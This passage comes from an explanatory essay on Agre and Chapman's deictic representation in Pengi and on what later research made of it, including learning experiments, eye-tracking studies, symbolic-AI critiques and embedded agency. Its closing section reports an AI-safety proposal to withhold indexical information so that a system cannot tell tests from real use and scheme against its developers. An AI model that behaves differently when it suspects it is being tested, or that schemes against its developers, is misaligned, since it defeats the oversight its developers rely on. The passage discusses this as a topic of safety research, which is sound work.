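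The researchers then traced the problem to exploration. A learner has to try random actions, and a random shift of focus made a deictic agent lose its place, so the same "pick up" command then had a quite different result. Further experiments ruled out the length of the best strategy as the cause, though it took nine actions for a deictic agent and only four for the agent with names. When the researchers removed the actions that moved markers and made "pick up" take the top block of the stack in focus, the deictic agents learned as fast as the agent with names in the smaller world and slightly faster in the larger one, but still didn't find the best strategy.

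Memory did not fully solve the problem either. An agent that looks from the table straight to a red block can't tell from that history whether the green block is underneath. The decision trees also kept growing, because they treated different histories leading to the same situation as different situations. Finney and colleagues described a vicious circle in which the agent needs to tell situations apart to learn a good strategy, but its history helps it do so only once it has one.

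Pengi avoided this problem because Agre and Chapman decided what each marker was for and wired in the circuitry to keep it in place. The learners had to discover such conventions by accident. The experiment is good evidence that these conventions are hard to learn, at least with the methods of 2002. It is weaker evidence against describing things relative to the agent, because the deictic agents also saw much less than the agent they were compared with. Several later systems keep the agent-relative descriptions but let the agent see everything.

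### Predicting what happens next

Finney and colleagues suggested that an agent might do better to learn how its world changes, or to describe relations between objects, perhaps naming the objects deictically. *Learning sparse relational transition models* (2018) combines these ideas and credits Agre and Chapman with introducing deictic reference to AI. Its program learns rules that predict what happens when a simulated robot pushes stacks of objects around a cluttered table. Each rule starts from the object the robot is acting on and picks out other relevant objects by their relation to it, such as "the object on top of the object I am pushing". The program chooses these references itself, one at a time. It needed less data than a program that learned a single model of the whole scene.

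In machine learning, "world model" now usually means a learned predictor, a function that takes the current state and an action and estimates the next state. Unlike the store of named objects that Agre attacked, a predictor may represent the state as just a list of numbers, with no name for any object. Agre's complaint that designers simply assume the link between a symbol and its object has less force if the predictor learns from the agent's own sensors. His complaint about meaningless distinctions still applies to a predictor that tries to forecast everything in view. The 2018 program avoids this problem by including only a few objects in each rule.

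Researchers are still developing object-based predictors. Ugadiarov and colleagues (2025) combined one with a reinforcement learner to exploit the relations between objects. But an agent can also use relative descriptions without predicting anything.

### Measuring from the player

Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, tested agent-relative descriptions on 13 Atari games. Programs that learn from lists of objects usually receive each object's position on the screen. The researchers instead subtracted the position and velocity of an "anchor", normally the player's character, from those of each object. A pot of treasure five pixels to the player's right then has the same position in the program's input wherever the two are on the screen. This addresses the problem that Mozer noticed in the 1980s.

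Switching from screen positions to relative positions raised the score of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, from 0.54 to 1.10, where 1 is human level. The same change raised a simpler network's score from 0.62 to 0.77. When the researchers shifted the whole picture after training, the transformer with screen positions lost half its score, while the one with relative positions lost about 1%.

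They then varied the anchor in a game of tag. The program made 22.4 catches per episode with the player as the anchor and 20.7 with its target as the anchor. It made only 1.4 with a fixed landmark, 0.7 with an irrelevant moving object, and 1.8 with screen positions. Positions relative to the landmark also stay the same when the whole scene shifts, so that property can't explain the gain. The positions had to be relative to something that mattered for the decision, which fits Agre's view that representations should reflect an agent's purposes as well as its location.

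Derstroff and colleagues' program only partly resembles Pengi. It receives every object on the screen and has no roles such as the-bee-I-am-attacking. Their work draws on research on human spatial reasoning and multi-agent learning, not on Agre and Chapman. They choose the anchor by hand for each game and assume that objects are detected perfectly. For the Atari games, they read the objects from the game's memory, much as Pengi did.

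### Roles inside a planner

Planning researchers have also adopted the idea of naming things by role. *On Policy Reuse* (2024) describes general strategies for planning problems that use registers, which are memory slots for objects. A strategy can refer to the number of blocks above the block in register zero, whichever block that is. *Learning How to Search for Plans with Exponentially Less Space* (Drexler, Fritzsche and colleagues, 2026) compares these registers to deictic representations. In the paper's ferry problem, one register holds the next car to move.

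A language model writes the strategies, and other software checks them on training problems and reports what went wrong, so the learner doesn't have to discover how to use its registers through random exploration. Each of the two strategies for stacking blocks has five rules, took about half an hour or less to learn and cost about $1.20. Across all problem types, the strategies solved 1,709 of 1,890 test problems, more than any of the three planners in the comparison. But every strategy relies on a complete symbolic description of the situation, with a name for every object. This is the world model Agre wanted to do without, and the system never has to find the objects by looking.

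Drexler and colleagues also give a more precise answer to Ginsberg's question of how far an agent can get without stopping to think. Some of their strategies contain "choose" rules, which try one object and go back to try another if the first fails. A strategy without these rules never searches and quickly determines whether a problem has a solution, so it can't cover a class of problems for which that question is NP-hard unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. This limit depends on the kind of problem, whereas Ginsberg's depended on the number of sensors. Of the 43 strategies, 32 need no choose rules, including both of those for stacking blocks. The strategies for Sokoban, a warehouse puzzle in which one bad push can leave a box permanently stuck, need them.

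## What became of the idea in debates on situated cognition and embedded agency?

Agre meant his theory to describe people as well as programs. Some of the best evidence that people work this way comes from *Deictic codes for the embodiment of cognition* (Ballard, Hayhoe and colleagues, 1997), which applied Agre and Chapman's idea of deictic strategies to eye movements. Someone who wants to pick up a cup usually looks at it first, then moves a hand to where they are looking. The brain can then use "where I'm looking" in place of the cup's position in the room.

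### Looking again instead of remembering

Ballard and colleagues asked people to copy a pattern of coloured blocks on a computer screen, using a mouse. The screen showed the model to copy, a supply of loose blocks, and a workspace for the copy. The subjects' only instruction was to work as fast as possible. Someone who memorised two blocks at a time, which is well within people's ability, would have needed to look at the model four times. The subjects sometimes looked at it as many as 18 times.

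They often looked twice for a single block. They looked at the model, picked up a block, looked at the model again, and put the block down. Ballard and colleagues inferred that the first look was for the block's colour and the second for its position. A subject who already remembered one of these could skip a look and save time:

| Sequence | Seconds per block | Already in memory |
|---|---|---|
| Model, pick up, model, put down | 3.0 | Nothing |
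| Pick up, model, put down | 2.5 | Colour |
| Model, pick up, put down | 2.0 | Position |
| Pick up, put down | 1.5 | Colour and position |

All seven subjects used the slowest sequence most often, even though the researchers had told them to hurry. They seldom skipped both looks until the last block or two.

The researchers concluded that holding something in memory takes more effort than looking again. If so, people should memorise more when looking gets harder. When the model and the copy were 70 degrees apart, the subjects did rely more on memory, and the average number of looks per block fell from 1.3 to 1.0. When all the blocks were the same colour, the subjects looked only 0.7 times per block, although their eyes had just as much spare time while their hands moved. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that the subjects made unnecessary checks because the eyes move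 faster than the hand.

Another experiment, with three subjects, tested what people remembered from one look to the next. While a subject's eyes were moving back to the model, the computer sometimes changed the colour of a block that the subject hadn't copied yet. If it changed the next block before the subject had picked one up, the subject looked at the model for only about 50 milliseconds longer than usual. This suggests that people hadn't remembered the block's colour from their earlier looks. If the change came after the subject had picked up a matching block, the subject looked for 129 milliseconds longer than usual. Even then, most subjects didn't notice the change. They found a neighbouring block in the model that matched the one they were holding, and copied that instead.

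These results are close to what Agre would expect. The subjects registered the colour of the-block-I-am-copying when they needed a colour and its position when they needed a position, though they looked at the same place both times. But they still used some memory. They remembered the colour of the block in hand, and they remembered more when looking took more effort. The pattern they were copying also stayed still and in view, unlike the bees in Pengo.

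The experiments also provide little evidence about Pengi's mechanisms. Gaze can point at only one thing at a time, while Pengi has six markers that can all follow moving objects. Ballard and colleagues assigned any pointers beyond gaze and attention to working memory, which Pengi's central system doesn't have.

They did suggest a reason why a brain would get by with few pointers. If a learner has M pointers, V routines for looking and handling, and a task of s steps, the number of sequences it may have to search grows as

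$$(MV)^s$$

If a program chooses one of ten routines and one pointer at each of six steps, there are 64 million possible sequences with two pointers and 729 million with three. This is a rough worst case, but it is consistent with the trouble that Finney and colleagues' programs later had in learning to move their own markers.

### Are Pengi's entities ordinary symbols?

Ballard and colleagues used the bees from Pengi to explain what gaze does. In their example, a computer's memory has a cell for the-bee-chasing-me, which holds the address of one bee's record. When another bee takes the lead, the computer changes the address instead of copying the whole record. They argued that gaze works the same way, with the world in place of the computer's memory. Most programmers would call such a cell a variable, a term Agre had resisted using for entities.

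Vera and Simon (1993), in *Situated Action*, had already made a similar point as an objection. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, and Alonso Vera were defending the view that intelligence consists of processing symbols. They criticised situated action, a loose family of theories, including Agre and Chapman's, that emphasised an agent's dealings with its immediate surroundings over internal plans and models. They argued that situated action was no alternative to symbolic AI because its programs were full of symbols.

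Vera and Simon defined a symbol as a pattern that a system can compare with other patterns and that designates something. To designate a thing, the pattern must give the system access to it, so that the system can affect the thing or be affected by it. By this definition, the-bee-that-is-chasing-me is a symbol for whichever bee is chasing the agent. Vera and Simon pointed out that if a symbol had to stand for the same thing every time, ordinary phrases like "that bee" and "she" wouldn't be symbols either.

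Vera and Simon's best evidence was a program for the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a stack of disks must be moved from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The program looks for the largest disk that isn't yet on the goal peg. If it can move that disk there, it does. If not, it looks for the largest disk in the way and tries to move that one to the remaining peg, and so on until it finds a legal move. Then it starts again. It keeps no list of subgoals, so it can continue even if someone rearranges the disks halfway through. They considered it an ordinary symbolic program, yet it picks out disks by their current role, much as Pengi picks out bees.

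They also mentioned a model of an expert Super Mario player, built in the symbolic system Soar, with a "closest-enemy" attribute that could take different objects as its value. They argued that Pengi's markers were internal representations, since the markers were inside the program and not physically attached to the bees.

These examples show that describing things by their role doesn't set Pengi apart from symbolic programs. Vera and Simon were less fair in suggesting that Agre and Chapman claimed to do without representation. Chapman had written that representation mostly gets in the way of concrete activity, but deictic representation is a theory of representation, and Agre had presented it as one. By Vera and Simon's own account, a symbol system also has a memory where it stores symbols and builds them into larger structures, but Pengi stores very little, and its tokens have no parts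 to combine.

A finding from the Tower of Hanoi also fits poorly with Agre and Chapman's view that people resort to planning when routine activity breaks down. Beginners often solve the puzzle by looking, as the program does, but with practice they tend to switch to planning how to move whole stacks of disks at once. The puzzle is unusually well suited to planning, since nothing moves unless the player moves it.

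Agre replied in the same journal. According to the LibreTexts chapter *Symbols and Situations*, he accused Vera and Simon of relying on a vague worldview instead of a definite theory, and complained that "just about anything can seem 'symbolic' if you look at it right." He had a point, because they were willing to count the firing of a single neuron as a symbol, even in a hard-wired reflex. If a reflex is symbolic, calling Pengi symbolic explains little about how it works. In his reply, *Situated Action*, Clancey objected that Vera and Simon had confused structures in the brain with the symbols that people write down, look at and rearrange.

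In a 1996 message to a mailing list, Agre called Simon brilliant but said that debating him in print had been frustrating. He thought Vera and Simon treated every departure from their own view of the mind as behaviourism, the older school of psychology that explained action by stimulus and response. They had remarked on situated action's resemblance to behaviourism. Agre said he was looking for an alternative to both behaviourism and their view.

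Agre later conceded part of his critics' case. In *Toward a Critical Technical Practice* (Agre 1997), he explained that AI researchers stretch their vocabulary so easily that they can describe any new program as having knowledge or following plans, and then conclude that it contains nothing new. But he also admitted that Pengi hadn't been the clear alternative he and Chapman had hoped for. It could keep track of an individual bee only by following it across the screen, which he compared to the way an earlier program of his had kept track of blocks by name. This was partly because the bees in the game Pengo move unpredictably, so Pengi couldn't rely on the stable arrangements that make it easy to keep track of a mug on a desk.

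This concession matters because Agre's theory relied heavily on stable surroundings. Pengi implemented the part of the theory about roles and markers, but the game offered little opportunity to implement the part about habits and places.

### A complaint from the other side

Hubert Dreyfus had attacked symbolic AI since the 1960s, and his reading of Heidegger was a major influence on Agre and Chapman. But like Simon, he criticized Pengi, arguing in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (Dreyfus 2007) that the program was not Heideggerian enough. He credited Agre with seeing that people deal with things through their uses, but objected that Agre then turned those uses into objects for a program to detect. When an ice cube with the right function is near the penguin, Pengi follows a rule to kick it. Dreyfus saw no skill in this, and Pengi does not learn from experience.

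For Dreyfus, a person absorbed in what they are doing responds to a thing without first recognising it as having a certain function. If you leave a familiar room while deep in conversation, you go out without experiencing the door as a door, or as the-door-I-am-leaving-by. What draws you to the door also changes with everything else you care about at the time, whereas Pengi's designers decided in advance which things could matter and how it should respond to each.

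Vera and Simon would have agreed with much of this description, since they too thought that Pengi had a fixed set of functional categories with responses attached. They considered this normal for an intelligent system, while Dreyfus thought it failed to capture what is distinctive about human skill. Agre's remark that the hyphenated names are only for the theorist doesn't fully answer Dreyfus, because Pengi's circuits still embody the categories that the names describe.

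Dreyfus's argument weakens the claim that Pengi illustrates how people carry out everyday activities, since people acquire new skills and their sense of what matters shifts without anyone rewiring them. It doesn't show that a program needs Heideggerian experience to choose good moves in a game.

In later writing, Agre recalled that he had first read Heidegger's *Being and Time* as a specification for a machine, and made progress only when he began reading it as a description of what ordinary activity is like. He also came to think that nobody could break completely with AI's methods, because a new intuition needs a new technique, and that technique has to work alongside older ones that tend to bring back the old assumptions. On this account, Pengi was an incremental technical advance, and the accompanying philosophical criticism was a separate contribution.

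In 2022 Chapman came across an old letter in which Dreyfus had kindly told him and Agre that practically everything in their 1986 paper on abstract reasoning was wrong. Chapman went further in a note on Meaningness, writing that it had taken him at least a few years to understand that the criticism was entirely correct. The letter was about that paper rather than Pengi, so it doesn't settle whether Dreyfus was right about the program.

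Heidegger's followers disagree about whether a better program could do what Pengi didn't. According to the full title of Dreyfus's article, fixing Heideggerian AI would require making it more Heideggerian, which suggests that it could in principle be fixed. *Making AI Philosophical Again*, a sympathetic study of Agre's work, argues that the openness of human existence can't be programmed at all. If that is right, we can learn little about deictic representation in particular from Pengi's shortcomings, since every other program would have them too.

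### Agents inside their world

Embedded agency is the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about and smaller than it. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant set out the problem in 2018, starting with the example of someone playing a video game. The player is outside the game, affects it only by pressing buttons, and can in principle hold a model of the whole game in their head. An agent in the real world can't view the world from outside, and a complete model of the world would have to include the agent and the model itself.

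This sounds like Agre's criticism of world models, but Pengi belongs on the opposite side of the comparison, because it plays a video game and sees the whole board from above. Agre later considered this bird's-eye view a confusion inherited from conventional AI, where diagrams drawn from above make it seem natural for an agent to represent everything. Because Pengi had no body and so no real location, anything on the screen might matter at any moment.

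An embedded agent faces the indexing problem when it has to work out which part of its model a new piece of information belongs to. Suppose a colleague examines a machine and reports that X is 2, but you don't know which quantity in your own model of the machine the colleague calls X. Agreeing on names usually helps, but names can mislead. A database field called "date" might hold the day someone signed a document or the day it arrived. The problem also comes up when nobody else is involved, as when you are lost and see a distinctive building that you can't place on your map.

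An ordinary program can list all its variables with their values, but an embedded agent's world has too many variables to list. The agent needs a compressed model, just as a few lines of code can describe a very long computation. For example, a short program can calculate a factorial by repeatedly calling itself on a smaller number. If you stop it partway and read a value, you have to record which call the value came from without writing out every call, and you may know only that it was between the tenth and the twentieth.

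Pengi had a small version of this problem, since its circuit had to match each operator's result to the objects it concerned. Keeping each result for one extra tick was enough, because Pengi received only results it had just requested. That wouldn't help with a photograph that turns up unexplained, or with an old fact that becomes relevant a week later. The indexing problem arises when an agent adds to a large model it already has, whereas Agre asked how an agent can act without one.

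A more philosophical argument is that all reference depends on a standpoint. "The dog over there" can't simply be shorthand for an objective description, such as the dog at a certain latitude and longitude, because a large enough universe could contain another Earth with a dog at the same coordinates. A unique address would have to get longer as the universe got larger, and nobody uses such addresses, so they can't explain how people refer to dogs. Referring from a standpoint is more like the way every computer can reach itself at the same standard address, even when it isn't connected to a network. According to this argument, even "the physical world" refers to something only from where the speaker stands.

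Critics reply that the argument supports at most a conclusion about reference. It doesn't follow that the things people refer to depend on a standpoint, and it isn't obvious that a word for a whole class, such as "dogs", works like "the dog over there". This is a good objection to the stronger versions of the argument, but it hardly affects Agre's position. He needed only the more modest claim that agents seldom use globally unique names, and the example of the dog supports that.

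Agre and Chapman briefly considered how an agent gets from its own standpoint to a more objective view. Their 1986 paper on Meaningness takes an example from Brian Cantwell Smith. A hungry creature can act on a signal, "hungry", that doesn't specify who is hungry. To think about anyone else's hunger, it has to represent itself explicitly, as in "I am hungry", and then generalise to "x is hungry" before it can consider whether the bear is hungry. Agre and Chapman thought that people need this kind of translation to reason about cereal boxes in general, or about boxes somewhere else, but they didn't build a program that could do it.

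Smith is also the main historical connection between the two literatures. The argument about standpoints draws on his later book, *On the Origin of Objects*, while Agre and Chapman drew on his work from the 1980s, so neither line of thought descends from the other. The work on the indexing problem also developed without reference to Agre and Chapman. A 2010 online discussion of third-person representation provides a direct but slight link to Pengi, which was used there as an example of how much calculation a robot can avoid if it only needs to dodge a rock aimed at its head. The same discussion included the point that an agent that stores facts about itself under its own name will get confused when it meets another agent with the same name.

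More recent discussions of AI safety make a related distinction within situational awareness, which is an AI system's knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in. Someone who knew every physical fact about the past, present and future could still learn something by finding out which person they were or what time it was. Some researchers therefore separate a system's model of the world from its indexical information about its own place in it. They suggest that developers might make a system safer by withholding the indexical information, because a system that can't tell a test from the real world would find it harder to scheme against its developers. One objection is that ordinary requests reveal a lot of this information. For example, a system that helps to plan an advertising campaign can infer a good deal about where its work will be used. Another objection is that a system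 without indexical information could still do harm if a malicious user told it what to do.

This proposal starts with a complete model and treats the agent's own position as an extra fact to add or withhold, whereas Agre started with the agent's position and purposes and added other knowledge only where the activity required it. The two also use "indexical" differently. Pengi always represents where the nearest bee is relative to the penguin, but it doesn't represent the fact that it is a program running on a computer at MIT.
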